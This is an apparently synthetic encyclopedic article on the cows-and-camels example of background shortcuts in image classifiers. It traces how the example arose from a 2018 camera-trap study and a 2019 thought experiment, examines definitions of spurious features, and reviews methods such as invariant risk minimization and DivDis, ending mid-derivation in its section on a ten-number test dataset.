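# The cows-and-camels test of background shortcuts in image classifiers

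## The task and where it came from

The cows-and-camels task is a test problem in machine learning, where programs learn rules from examples. It tests whether a program that has learned to tell cows from camels in photographs relies on the appearance of the animals or of the ground under them. In the training photographs, most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand. The test photographs break that pattern. A program that recognises the animals should do about equally well on both sets, whereas one that relies on the ground will do well on the training set and badly on the test set.

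Papers on the reliability of image recognition often mention the cows-and-camels example, which was not an actual experiment, at least in the form people usually describe. It combines cows from a 2018 paper, whose measurements concerned other animals, with camels from a 2019 thought experiment.

### Two animals, two backgrounds

A *classifier* is a function that takes an input, here a picture, and returns one label from a fixed list, here "cow" or "camel". Its rule comes from training rather than being written by hand. Training adjusts the numbers inside the function (in recent work, a neural network) until its outputs match the labels people have given to a set of example pictures. The usual method, *empirical risk minimization* (ERM), pools all the training pictures and chooses the numbers that give the lowest average error over the pool. "Risk" means expected error, and "empirical" means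 measured on the data at hand.

Two animals and two backgrounds make four kinds of picture. The *match rate*, p, is the share of pictures in which the animal stands on its usual background. Suppose p is 95% and half of the animals are cows. A rule that ignores the animal and labels every grass picture "cow" and every sand picture "camel" then gives the following results.

| Kind of picture | Number in 1,000 training pictures | Answer of the background-only rule |
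|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 475 | "cow", right |
| Camel on sand | 475 | "camel", right |
| Cow on sand | 25 | "camel", wrong |
| Camel on grass | 25 | "cow", wrong |

This *background-only rule* is right exactly when animal and background match, so its accuracy equals p. It scores 95% on the training pictures, but would score 50% on a test with p at 50% and only 5% on a test with p at 5%. A rule that goes by the animal has the same accuracy at every value of p, as long as the animals are equally easy to see on both backgrounds. Changing p therefore separates two rules that the training pictures hardly distinguish. If p were 100% in training, the pictures would not distinguish them at all, and ERM would not favor the animal rule. At 95%, a perfect animal rule does better than the background-only rule on only 50 of every thousand training pictures.

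The *training distribution* is the statistical source of the training pictures. It covers how often each of the four kinds appears and how weather, cameras and poses vary. The *test distribution* is the source of the test pictures. The two are usually the same, because researchers shuffle one collection and set part of it aside for testing. The part set aside therefore also has a match rate of about 95%, so the background-only rule scores about 95% on the test.

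Such a rule is a *shortcut*: it does well on the training data by using something other than what the designer meant the model to use. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) grouped many cases under this name in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They count a rule as a shortcut only if it also does well on fresh data from the training distribution but fails on data from a different one. To demonstrate this, they trained a simple network on pictures of stars and moons in which the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. Position therefore fitted the labels as well as shape did. The network easily classified new pictures with the same layout, but fell to random guessing when the positions changed. The same paper describes a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans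 from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and combined this with the hospital's pneumonia rate to make a reasonably good guess.

An *environment* is a set of data collected under one set of conditions, such as one country or one camera. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of cow pictures from two countries, where 80% of the cows stand in green pastures in the first country and 90% in the second. The difference shows that the link between cows and grass depends on where the pictures were taken, while a cow has the features of a cow in both countries. ERM pools the two sets and so discards this information. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that researchers cause this loss themselves. For example, the makers of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, shuffled samples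 from different writers so that the training and test sets would contain similar mixtures. This removed any record of what stays the same from one writer to the next.

### Cows by the sea and twenty locations

*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) opens with three photographs of cows and the tags that a commercial image-recognition service returned for them. The service tagged the cow on a pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. It did worse on the two photographs of cows by the sea, missing the animals altogether in one and identifying them only as "mammal" in the other. The cow-on-the-beach example comes from these photographs. They are weak evidence, because outsiders do not know which pictures the company trained its service on, and three photographs taken in different places differ in more than their backgrounds. Beery, Van Horn and Perona used them as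 an illustration and then measured the problem with other material.

That material came from camera traps, which ecologists fix in one place and passing animals trigger. These images suit the question better than holiday pictures because the background hardly changes from one image to the next and no photographer chooses the framing. The dataset holds 57,868 images from 20 locations in the American Southwest, in 15 classes that include neither cows nor camels. The researchers trained classifiers on images from some of the locations, then tested them on new images from those locations and on images from locations not used in training. They did this once with whole images and once with images cropped to the animal. They measured top-1 error, the share of images for which the classifier's first choice is wrong.

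| Input | Error at known locations | Error at new locations | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 19.06% | 41.04% | 21.98 points | 2.15 |
| Cropped to the animal | 8.14% | 19.56% | 11.42 points | 2.40 |

The first row shows that a test at known locations badly understates the error at new ones, but it doesn't show why. If the classifiers had failed at new locations only because they had learned the old backgrounds, cropping out most of the background should have closed most of the gap. Cropping halves the gap in percentage points, but it also cuts the error at known locations by more than half, so the ratio between new and known locations rises slightly. Besides removing scenery, cropping gives the animal more of the pixels that the classifier receives, which helps at every location. Because the error falls by about the same proportion at both kinds of location, the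 improvement looks more like the result of a better view of the animal than of removing a shortcut. Camera sites can also differ in lighting, viewing angle, distance and mix of species, as well as background.

Later work with newer networks found a larger effect from the background. *Towards Zero-Shot Camera Trap Image Categorization* (Vyskočil and Picek, 2024) used the same dataset and compared whole images, images cropped to the animal, and cropped images with the remaining background blanked out by a segmentation program. On whole images, the three best networks were between 23 and 33 points less accurate at the new location than at the known ones. Cropping reduced this gap to between 10 and 15 points, mostly by raising accuracy at the new location, as one would expect if the networks had relied on the background. Blanking out the remaining background barely changed the gap, which was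 then between 11 and 17 points.

The new-location images in this comparison all come from a single site, so a peculiarity of that site could explain part of the result. The segmentation program also often failed on infrared pictures and small animals, so blanking may have removed some of the animal along with the background. Still, a gap of ten points or more in images with little or no scenery left is hard to attribute to scenery. The same paper also shows that accuracy at known locations can be a poor guide to accuracy at a new one. Of the nine networks compared on whole images, the one with the highest accuracy at known locations, 86.8%, had the lowest at the new location, 35.8%.

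Beery returned to cropping in *To crop or not to crop* (2024), where Ahumada, Beery and colleagues found that classifying the cropped animal instead of the whole image improved the F1 score, which reflects both missed animals and false alarms, by around 25% when averaged over species on a very large dataset. They still say that accuracy drops outside the ecosystems in which a model was trained. Two papers from late 2026 call generalisation to new locations a "persistent difficulty": *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026), on fine-tuning models for British wildlife, and *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026), on real-time alerts from camera traps. *Standing on Open Shoulders* also attributes the gap that Beery, Van Horn and Perona measured largely to models learning to exploit the repeated backgrounds at fixed cameras. That is a common reading of the 2018 study, but the study's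 own results on cropped images only partly support it.

### The camels

Arjovsky and colleagues added camels a year later, in a thought experiment that opens their paper. They imagine a collection of labelled pictures in which most cows stand in green pastures and most camels in deserts. A convolutional neural network, the standard type of network for images at the time, trains on these pictures and then fails on easy pictures of cows on sandy beaches. They explain that the network minimised its training error by classifying green landscapes as cows and beige landscapes as camels.

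No such network existed. The paper's experiments use simulated numbers and handwritten digits in artificial colours. The paper uses the cow-and-camel story, whose outcome is invented, to motivate the training method it proposes. This thought experiment has made the problem clear to many readers, but it cannot show how often real networks behave this way, at what match rate they begin to, or whether they ignore the animal entirely or only give it too little weight.

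The wording, however, is easy to misread. After the first sentence, the passage drops the conditional and describes the training of the network as if it had happened, using "observe", "bewildered" and "later realize" to recount the failure and the discovery of its cause. It also cites earlier literature when it mentions cows and camels. A hurried reader could well conclude that somebody had done the experiment and that the citation led to it.

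Several papers have mistakenly presented the cows-and-camels example as a published result. In *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*, Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues (2020) attribute it to an earlier paper, which they cite by number. They write that a convolutional network trained to classify camels from cows associated green pastures with cows and failed on sandy beaches. In *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) attribute the experiment to "Beery et al. (2018)" and write that the network relied on the colour of the background. In *Contemplating real-world object classification*, Borji (2021) asks the reader only to "consider" a model trained on camels in sand and cows on grass, but he then states that this model gets confused by cows in sandy surroundings and cites the 2018 paper for it. *Automated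 Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) cites the 2018 paper, along with three others, for the observation that models rely on correlated features, and one of its examples is a model that answers "camel" to a cow in the desert.

The 2018 paper does not support this account. It involved no training on cows or camels, and the service that tagged its three cow photographs did not label any of them "camel". Geirhos and colleagues stay closer to the original, with a cow on a beach and no camels, but they also go beyond the three photographs when they describe a network that "may appear to classify cows perfectly well" until the grass is gone. The error matters because a reader who believes the experiment took place will believe that researchers have watched a network adopt the background-only rule on natural photographs of these two animals, which the thought experiment only assumes.

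### What real photographs show

Nobody appears to have published the results of training a classifier on real photographs of cows and camels whose backgrounds correlate with the animal, then testing it on photographs without that correlation. Somebody may have done this as an exercise, since pictures of both animals are easy to find, but no such result is in the literature that cites the example.

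The premise of the story has at least some support. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) presents a method that breaks down a network's internal description of an image into everyday concepts. The paper applies the method to CIFAR-100, a widely used collection of small photographs, and finds "desert" more often in pictures of camels than in pictures of kangaroos. The comparison is with kangaroos, not cows, but it shows that an ordinary dataset, not built for the purpose, links camels to deserts.

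The closest test of the story's outcome uses birds instead of camels. In *Beyond Distribution Shift*, Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) took photographs from NICO++, a collection sorted by the context in which each object appears, and assembled a training set in which 90% of the pictures showed cows on grass or birds on water. They trained ResNet-18, a standard image network of modest size, and tested it on flipped pictures, with cows on water and birds on grass. Accuracy was 97.2% on the training pictures and 59.9% on the flipped ones. Heat maps of the image regions that mattered most to an early layer of the network highlighted mainly the background. When they trained again on a balanced set, with equal numbers of all four combinations of animal and background, accuracy on the flipped pictures rose to 80.2%.

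This is good evidence that the link between animal and background harms accuracy. The network was trained on cows and birds in both cases, and removing the link recovered about 20 points of accuracy, though the comparison assumes that the two training sets were otherwise alike. Accuracy fell similarly for a second pair of animals in the same paper, dogs outdoors and lizards on rock, from 87.2% in training to 63.9% with the link flipped.

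Yet the result does not match the thought experiment very closely. A network that used only the background would have been wrong on at least nine in ten of the flipped pictures. This one was right on about six in ten, so it must have relied considerably on the animals, though the background led it to some wrong answers. The background also does not explain the whole fall from 97.2%. After balanced training, when the background no longer predicted the animal, the network still scored 99.1% on its training pictures and only 80.2% on the test, a gap of 19 points. Cows and camels might well produce a worse result than cows and birds, because two large four-legged animals are harder to tell apart, which leaves more room for the background to influence the answer. This is a guess, but a fairly simple experiment would settle it.

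### Three things under one name

The name has since spread beyond the 2019 story. In *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery*, Aubin, Słowik and colleagues (2021) turned the story into a small artificial dataset called "cows versus camels". Each "picture" is a list of ten numbers, five for the animal and five for the background. The team, which includes three of the four people behind the thought experiment, says that a "green detector" would largely solve the original task, and they built the numbers so that this kind of detector does well in training. Researchers can run any method on the dataset and measure its error exactly.

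The third use is for image benchmarks with the same design, using photographs in which the dataset's maker controls how often object and background appear together. Most show animals other than cows and camels. Waterbirds, a well-known example, links land birds to land backgrounds, and classifiers trained on it do poorly on water birds over land.

Authors sometimes switch between the three without saying so. The thought experiment gives a clear idea but no data. The ten-number version gives exact results for a deliberately simple problem, and the benchmarks give measurements on images, each for its own animals and match rate. A claim that a method "fails on cows and camels" may therefore be based on ten columns of random numbers rather than on images of animals.

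## What makes the background spurious and the animal invariant

Researchers working on all three versions of the task call the background "spurious" and the animal "invariant", usually without saying why. They use at least three definitions, based on stability, causation and the designer's intention. The definitions agree about a clear photograph of a cow on a beach, which may be why researchers seldom say which one they mean. They give different answers for blurred pictures, species that live in a single habitat, and training sets in which every cow stands on grass.

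### Stability, causation and intention

Arjovsky and colleagues informally define a correlation as spurious if we do not expect it to hold in the future as it held in the past. In their example, the share of cows on grass differs between two countries, so we have no reason to expect a particular share in a third, but cows there will still look like cows. The definition applies to the link between a feature and a label rather than to the feature itself, so grass would still be a stable guide to the label "pasture".

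Whether a link is stable also depends on which future conditions one considers. For their theory, Arjovsky and colleagues include every condition they can imagine, even a world where someone has switched off the Sun. Someone sorting photographs from dairy farms considers a much narrower range, within which the link between grass and cows may be stable enough.

The causal definition removes some of this vagueness. It counts a feature only if the feature helps to determine the label. Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate it with three numbers. X₁ is random with variance σ². Y, the number to predict, is X₁ plus random noise of the same variance, and X₂ is Y plus noise of variance 1. X₁ is therefore a cause of Y, and X₂ an effect. The two training environments have σ² = 10 and σ² = 20. Fitting a linear rule in each environment separately gives these weights:

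| Inputs to the rule | Weights when σ² = 10 | Weights when σ² = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| X₂ only | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 |

Only the rule that uses X₁ alone has the same weight in both environments. It also fits the training data much worse than the other rules. When σ² = 10, its mean squared error is 10, compared with 0.95 for X₂ alone and 0.91 for both together. ERM therefore puts nearly all the weight on X₂, and its error can grow without limit if somebody later sets X₂ to an arbitrary value. Arjovsky and colleagues state a general version of this result. If Y always depends on its direct causes in the same way, but everything else may change, then a rule is invariant across all the resulting environments exactly when it predicts from only the direct causes of Y.

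The causal definition does not carry over neatly to cows. Cows stand on grass because they eat it and because farmers keep them there, so the background is partly an effect of the animal being a cow, much as X₂ is an effect of Y. But the animal's appearance in the photograph is also an effect of its being a cow. If Y is the species of the animal photographed, the picture contains no causes of Y, and the definition rules out the animal along with the grass. It keeps the animal and rules out the grass, as expected, only if Y is the label that a person wrote down after looking at the picture, because the animal's shape then helps cause the label.

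Geirhos and colleagues use the designers' intention to decide what counts as a shortcut. Their network sorted stars and moons by position, which was a shortcut because its designers wanted it to go by shape. They point out that at least three rules fitted the training pictures: shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. They write that which rule is the intended one is "clearly in the eye of the beholder", though people often have firm expectations. The intended rule may also differ from the one people use. In medicine, for instance, a designer may want a program to improve on human judgement.

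Whether the background or the animal is the shortcut depends on what the user wants to classify. The class names "cow" and "camel" seem to make that obvious, but a surveyor mapping habitats could train a classifier on the same photographs, labelled "pasture" and "desert". The animal would then be the shortcut, and a classifier that answered "desert" whenever it detected a camel would fail on camels in a meadow. If animal and background match in 95% of the photographs, the surveyor's labels would differ from a zoologist's on 50 in every thousand. Only those 50 show which of the two the user wants to classify.

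### The condition in symbols

To make stability testable, Arjovsky and colleagues compare environments. Let X be a picture and Y its label, 1 for a cow and 0 for a camel. Let Φ (phi) be a function that extracts a feature from the picture, for example whether the ground is grass or sand. The feature is invariant if

E[Yᵉ | Φ(Xᵉ) = h] = E[Yᶠ | Φ(Xᶠ) = h]

for every pair of environments e and f, and for every value h that the feature takes in both. E stands for the expected value, and the bar means "given that". In words, among pictures with the same value of the feature, the expected label is the same in every environment. With labels of 1 and 0, the expected label is simply the share of cows. Three invented countries show how the condition works.

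| Share of cows among pictures with this feature | Country A: match rate 80%, half the animals are cows | Country B: match rate 90%, half are cows | Country C: match rate 90%, one in ten is a cow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 80% | 90% | 50% |
| Clear view of a cow | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Blurred outline that fits both animals equally well | 50% | 50% | 10% |

Grass fails the condition, as it should. Although 90% of the cows stand on grass in both B and C, grass also fails between them, because camels are so common in C that they make up half the animals on grass there. The blurred outline in the last row also fails once the mix of animals changes, which is less expected because the outline belongs to the animal, not the background. The animal is therefore reliably invariant only where its appearance determines the label or, in the terms of later papers, where the invariant feature is fully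 informative.

A useless feature can also meet the condition. A Φ that returns the same value for every picture meets it if the overall share of cows is the same in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge this, and look for features that are both predictive and invariant.

The environments must also differ in the right way. If every country were like B, grass would pass with the same 90% everywhere. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) defines a measure of how differently the environments disturb the spurious link. When the measure is zero, even unlimited data may not be enough to identify the invariant part of the input. A few very different environments can therefore be more useful than many similar ones, and the paper recommends estimating the differences before blaming a failure on the algorithm. Researchers cannot create these differences at will.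 Arjovsky and colleagues note that splitting one collection at random produces two environments with the same distribution, while splitting it by some arbitrary variable may create new spurious links and destroy the invariance of interest.

### When the background is good evidence

A feature can fail the invariance condition and still be informative. Suppose a photograph shows a blurred animal on grass, and its outline fits a camel twice as well as a cow. If the two animals are equally common and the match rate is 95%, grass is 19 times as likely with a cow as with a camel. If the blur is unrelated to the background, the two pieces of evidence multiply, giving odds of 19 to 2 in favour of a cow. The table repeats the calculation for other match rates, and for a clear view that fits a camel a thousand times better than a cow.

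| Match rate where the picture was taken | Chance of a cow, blurred outline | Chance of a cow, clear view of a camel |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 2% |
| 50% | 33% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 3% | under 0.01% |

The grass is useful for identifying the animal in a blurred picture, at least in a place where the match rate is known to be high, but it adds very little when the picture is clear, whatever the match rate.

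Human vision seems to work roughly this way. People recognise objects faster in their expected surroundings, according to research reviewed by Geirhos and colleagues, but removing the surroundings affects their answers much less than a network's. In *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025) object to dismissing every frequent pairing of object and background as a spurious correlation. They cite studies in which people use context to identify objects in cluttered or ambiguous scenes. Their own examples include a spectacled bear whose facial markings are partly hidden, so that its surroundings help to identify it, and a cheetah photographed after a snowfall in South Africa, where the surroundings wrongly suggest a snow leopard.

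Janouskova and colleagues' method is meant to keep the benefit of context without the harm. A detector first finds objects of any kind in a picture. A classifier then labels both the cropped object and the whole picture. The program weights the classifier's confidence in the crop's label by how clearly the detector found an object there, and weights its confidence in the whole picture's label similarly. It keeps the crop's label only if that label's weighted confidence is higher. They tested the method with ConvNeXt, a fairly small image network, and with SigLIP2, a much larger model trained to match pictures with text. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

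| Test | Model | Whole picture | Object only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals on common backgrounds | SigLIP2 | 92.0 | 91.0 | 92.6 |
| Animals on rare backgrounds | SigLIP2 | 82.4 | 83.0 | 84.3 |
| Animals on common backgrounds | ConvNeXt | 87.3 | 89.2 | 90.0 |
| Animals on rare backgrounds | ConvNeXt | 71.6 | 77.6 | 77.7 |
| Species of fungi | ConvNeXt | 47.6 | 45.0 | 48.2 |
| Dog breeds whose backgrounds change in the test | ConvNeXt | 37.9 | 94.3 | 83.0 |

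The first four rows are only weak evidence for the value of context. The combined method gives the best result in each, but its authors attribute part of the gain to ensembling, the general benefit of using two predictions instead of one, which does not depend on context. The gains from cropping also do not come only from removing scenery. Keeping the middle of each picture, without looking for the animal, raised ConvNeXt's accuracy on rare backgrounds by 5.1 points, compared with 6.0 for cropping to the detected object.

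Many fungi grow only under particular conditions, which the background shows. Removing the background lowered ConvNeXt's score on fungi by 2.6 points and that of BioCLIP, a model specialised in biology, by 4.9 points, although some of this loss may come from poor cropping, since the detector was less precise on fungi. If a fungus grows on one kind of wood wherever the classifier will run, the link between wood and species is stable across all the environments that matter, so the wood is an invariant feature under the stability definition. It becomes spurious once somebody photographs the fungus on a laboratory bench. Under the causal definition, the wood is spurious from the start, because somebody could move the fungus. A classifier that followed this definition would therefore lose useful accuracy in the forest to guard against photographs taken on a bench.

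The usual reply to the case for context is that evidence becomes less reliable when conditions change. In the calculation above, the probability for the blurred animal on the same grass drops from 90% to 3% as the match rate falls, so an observer who relies on the background needs to know the local match rate, or at least notice that it has changed. The combined method does neither, because it relies on the classifier's confidence, and a classifier trained on a strong link can be very confident when the link no longer holds. In the dog-breed test, adding the whole picture to the cropped object lowered accuracy from 94.3% to 83.0%. It is reasonable to call the background spurious if that means its weight from training may be wrong elsewhere, but the background still contains information.

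### If people make the labels

The paper by Arjovsky and colleagues that introduced the camels also contains an argument that ordinary training should often cope with them. It ends with a dialogue between two graduate students, Eric and Irma. Irma recalls a lecture by Bernhard Schölkopf, who works on causality in machine learning. According to Schölkopf, the relation between input and label tends to be stable when the input causes the label, and to vary when the label causes the input. In handwriting, the label causes the input, because the writer has a digit in mind before writing it.

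Eric disagrees about most labelled collections of pictures. Somebody looked at each picture and wrote down what it showed, so the picture caused the label. The collectors often asked several people to label each picture, so that the label would depend on the picture and as little as possible on chance. If people everywhere label in the same way, the expected label for a given picture is the same in every environment. Irma concludes that ERM, which estimates this expected label, has a good chance of success, and that this explains why it works so well in practice.

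The formal condition also holds if Φ returns the whole picture unchanged. A photograph of a cow on sand gets the label "cow" in every country, so the whole picture, background included, is an invariant feature. Only the frequency of each kind of picture varies between countries. On this view, a learner can keep the background as long as it labels every kind of picture correctly, because a rule that does so is right in every environment.

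This is a serious objection to how the paper introduces its own method, and it seems correct as far as it goes. It doesn't rule out the failure in the story, but it changes the diagnosis. A stable relation between picture and label exists, and training fails to find it. The students list several ways this can happen. The new pictures may lie outside anything the training data covered. The training pictures may be too few for a network with so many adjustable numbers, in which case training favours the simplest rule that fits, and Irma suggests that a large green texture may be simpler to detect than a cow. The network may also lack the capacity for the right rule. Eric adds that reaching zero error in every environment by ERM alone would take data from a great many of them. The experiment with cows and birds by Murali and colleagues fits this diagnosis, since people could have labelled the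 flipped pictures easily, yet the network's accuracy on them was only 59.9%.

The argument also doesn't apply where the label comes from something other than the picture, as when an X-ray is labelled with the result of a biopsy. And it assumes that labellers everywhere respond to a picture in the same way, which is doubtful for the blurred animal. A labeller who lives among grazing cows will probably call it a cow, partly because of the grass, while one used to camels on grass may call it a camel. The grass is then one of the causes of the first labeller's label, so it would qualify under even the causal definition.

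### When every cow stands on grass

At a match rate of 100%, the 50 pictures in every thousand on which the two rules disagreed are gone. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, use this version of cows and camels as their running example. They call such data *underspecified*, meaning that several rules explain the data equally well. To make this exact, they define the set of rules whose expected error on the training distribution is at most some small number ε. Here that set contains both the animal rule and the background-only rule, even when ε is zero. Neither more training pictures nor a test on pictures held back from the same collection can distinguish the two rules, because they give the same answer on all of them.

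The invariance condition does not help either. If every cow in every country stands on grass, the share of cows among the grass pictures is 100% everywhere, so grass meets the condition. The argument from human labelling also fails, since no labeller has ever seen a cow on sand. The choice between the rules depends on the learner's *inductive bias*, the preferences that come from its design, its training procedure and whatever it learned before. In the stars-and-moons experiment of Geirhos and colleagues, the network that learned position was fully connected, so it treated each pixel position separately. They note that a convolutional network given the same pictures could not have taken that shortcut, because its design prevents it.

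Suppose a network trained on such data answers "camel" to a cow on sand. The tester, who labels by animal, marks this wrong. The habitat surveyor would mark it right, because "camel" is the same class the surveyor calls "desert". The test score therefore measures how well the network's bias toward one feature matches the tester's intention, and the training pictures contain no evidence of that intention. Geirhos and colleagues make the same point about their own example, where no network could have inferred the intended rule from the data.

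An ordinary classifier receives only a class number, not the word "cow". Models such as SigLIP2 compare the picture with a phrase like "A photo of a cow", so what they learned about cows elsewhere can rule out the reading that the label refers to the background. This seems to matter in practice. On the dog breeds, Janouskova and colleagues measured 95.3% accuracy on whole pictures for SigLIP2, without any training on that dataset, against 37.9% for the ConvNeXt network that had trained on it. The two models differ greatly in size and earlier training, so the words may account for only part of the gap. SigLIP2 also scored nearly ten points lower on rare backgrounds than on common ones in the animal test, so using the word does not remove the effect of the scenery.

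### Keeping several rules and choosing later

If the data fit more than one answer, a learner can keep several and have a person choose between them. Lee and colleagues' method, DivDis, does this by training one network with two or more *heads*, final layers that share the rest of the network and each give their own label. Every head must fit the labelled pictures. The heads must also differ on a second set of unlabelled pictures from the conditions in which the classifier will work. For cows and camels, this set would include some cows on sand and camels on grass.

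The method makes the two heads' answers on the unlabelled pictures statistically independent by minimising their *mutual information*, a measure of how much one answer reveals about the other. It doesn't simply reward disagreement, because a head that always gave the opposite answer to the other would be using the same feature in reverse. A further term keeps each head from giving nearly every picture the same label. In the second stage, a person labels a few of the pictures on which the heads disagree most, and the program keeps the head that labels them most accurately. One picture of a cow in a desert would be enough to choose between an animal head and a background head. A person can also choose without new labels, by looking at heat maps of the image regions that each head relies on.

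For a test on photographs, Lee and colleagues took Waterbirds and removed every training picture in which bird and background did not match. They measured *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the combination of bird and background that the model handles worst. ERM scored 7.0%, far below the 50% expected from random guessing and close to the 0% that a background-only rule would score. This result is much closer to the cows-and-camels story than the result for cows and birds, where one picture in ten broke the pattern. DivDis scored 82.4% with 16 labels from the new conditions.

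The comparison with ERM favours DivDis, which had both extra labels and unlabelled pictures with the link broken. Two other comparisons are fairer. Choosing in the same way between two independently trained networks gave only 36.0%, so most of the gain comes from forcing the heads to differ. With only four labelled pictures from the new conditions, DivDis also did better than two methods that trained further on 128 such pictures.

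The gains were smaller on a shortcut that occurred naturally in the data. In a collection of chest X-rays, many patients with a collapsed lung already have a drain in place, and a classifier can learn to detect the drain instead. For patients without a drain, DivDis raised the AUC, a score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, from 0.717 to 0.737. DivDis also had trouble when several features competed. When four small images in a grid all predicted the label perfectly, a network with four heads classified the easiest, handwritten digits, with 99.4% accuracy. On the hardest, small colour photographs, its best head reached 53.4%, while a model trained on that feature without the competition reached 68.7%. This kind of search is therefore most likely to miss the animal if the animal is the hardest feature in the picture to learn.

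Stuart Armstrong and colleagues at Aligned AI developed a similar idea called *concept extrapolation*. Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Extrapolation*, define it as the ability to extend a concept, feature or goal safely from the context that defined it to a more general one. Leask, Armstrong and Gorman, in *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, demonstrated it on an old and probably untrue story in which the Pentagon trained a network to find tanks, but it learned the weather instead. They trained a classifier on pictures of tanks on bright days and forests without tanks on dark days, and it separated the two perfectly. It failed on unlabelled pictures where tanks and brightness were less closely linked. Their algorithm then used the unlabelled pictures to produce a second classifier that also fitted the training labels. A person could tell that one classifier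 used brightness and the other used tanks by looking at only the two pictures on which they disagreed most. The demonstration consists of sample pictures without accuracy figures, so it cannot show how reliably the method works.

All these methods need unlabelled pictures in which the link between animal and background is weaker than in training, but they differ in how much weaker it should be. D-BAT, which other researchers developed at about the same time as DivDis, trains a first network in the ordinary way and then a second one that disagrees with it as much as possible on the unlabelled pictures. When the first network has learned the background, the second will learn the animal only if the two rules disagree on every unlabelled picture, with all the cows on sand and all the camels on grass. DivDis is designed to find independent answers, and the animal and background rules are independent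 when half the pictures show the animal on its usual background. *ACE and Diverse Generalization* (2025) presents a later version of concept extrapolation that requires the user to set a minimum share of pictures on which the two rules disagree.

| Method | What it seeks on the unlabelled pictures | Match rate that suits it |
|---|---|---|
| D-BAT | As much disagreement as possible | 0% |
| DivDis | Statistically independent answers | 50% |
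| ACE | Disagreement on at least a chosen share | Any rate that leaves this share of mismatched pictures |

Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, proved the figures for D-BAT and for a variant of DivDis in a simple two-dimensional problem, then confirmed them on pictures that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck. Accuracy fell by up to 30 points as the unlabelled set moved away from a method's best match rate. Without labels for that set, a user may not know its match rate, and so may not know which method to choose.

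Benoit and colleagues also found that the learner's built-in preferences matter as much as before. On standard tests, including Waterbirds, replacing the best combination of network design and earlier training with the second best lowered performance by up to 20 points. They could choose unlabelled pictures that made one type of network succeed and another fall to random guessing, or the reverse. Training more than two rules brought no meaningful improvement. They assumed a perfect choice at the second stage throughout, so the losses come entirely from the search for candidate rules. If neither candidate recognises the animal, labelling the cow in the desert only helps to choose the better of two wrong rules.

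## The task reduced to ten numbers

Aubin and colleagues' ten-number version of cows and camels is the second of three small problems, each with a variant, for a total of six. They call them "unit tests", after the short checks that programmers run on single parts of a program. Because the method for generating every number is public, anyone can calculate what a simple rule should score and compare it with the scores of trained models. The trained models behaved almost exactly like the background-only rule, although the animal rule makes fewer errors even in training.

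### How to generate the examples

Each environment has a match rate p and a share of cows s. Four steps produce one example.

1. Choose "cow" with probability s, otherwise "camel". Then choose the animal's usual background (grass for a cow, sand for a camel) with probability p, otherwise the other background.
2. Draw five random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 0.1. Add 1 to each for a cow or subtract 1 from each for a camel, then multiply all five by 0.01. These are the animal numbers.
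3. Draw five more numbers from the same distribution. Add 1 to each for grass or subtract 1 from each for sand, and do not rescale them. These are the background numbers.
4. Add up the five animal numbers. The label is 1 (cow) if the sum is positive and 0 (camel) if it is not.

There are three environments, with 10,000 training examples in each. The counts below are the expected ones.

| | First environment | Second environment | Third environment |
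|---|---|---|---|
| Match rate p | 95% | 97% | 99% |
| Share of cows s | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| Cows on grass | 2,850 | 4,850 | 6,930 |
| Camels on sand | 6,650 | 4,850 | 2,970 |
| Cows on sand | 150 | 150 | 70 |
| Camels on grass | 350 | 150 | 30 |
| Share of cows among examples with grass | 89.1% | 97.0% | 99.6% |

The animal and background numbers are generated the same way, except for their scale. A cow's animal numbers lie around 0.01, with a standard deviation of about 0.003, and the numbers for grass lie around 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.3. Before scaling, the sum of the five animal numbers averages 5 for a cow and −5 for a camel, with a standard deviation of 0.71, so it has the wrong sign less than once in a trillion examples. The label therefore practically always matches the animal chosen in step 1. The animal numbers are enough to determine the label, and the dataset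 has no examples like the blurred outline, where grass would be useful evidence.

The last row of the table shows that the share of cows among examples with grass differs between environments, so grass fails the invariance condition. Among examples whose animal numbers have a positive sum, the share of cows is 100% in all three environments. A method that compares environments therefore has enough evidence to distinguish the two features.

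In the "scrambled" variant, the program multiplies each list of ten numbers by a rotation matrix, which it chooses at random once and uses for every environment. Each input then mixes animal and background. The rotation loses no information, since the opposite rotation would recover the original list. A program could solve the plain version simply by trying all 1,023 possible selections of input columns and keeping one that gives the same rule in every environment. This doesn't work in the scrambled version because no selection of columns isolates the animal, so a method has to learn which combinations of inputs to use.

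### What the background-only rule should score

For the test, the program generates new examples in the same way and then shuffles the background numbers among the examples in each environment. Each example keeps its animal numbers and label but gets the five background numbers of another example, picked at random. Grass is as common as before but is no longer linked to cows. In the scrambled variant, the shuffling comes before the rotation.

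Let g be the share of examples with grass. After shuffling, the background-only rule is wrong about every cow that receives sand and every camel that receives grass, so its expected error is

s(1 − g) + (1 − s)g.

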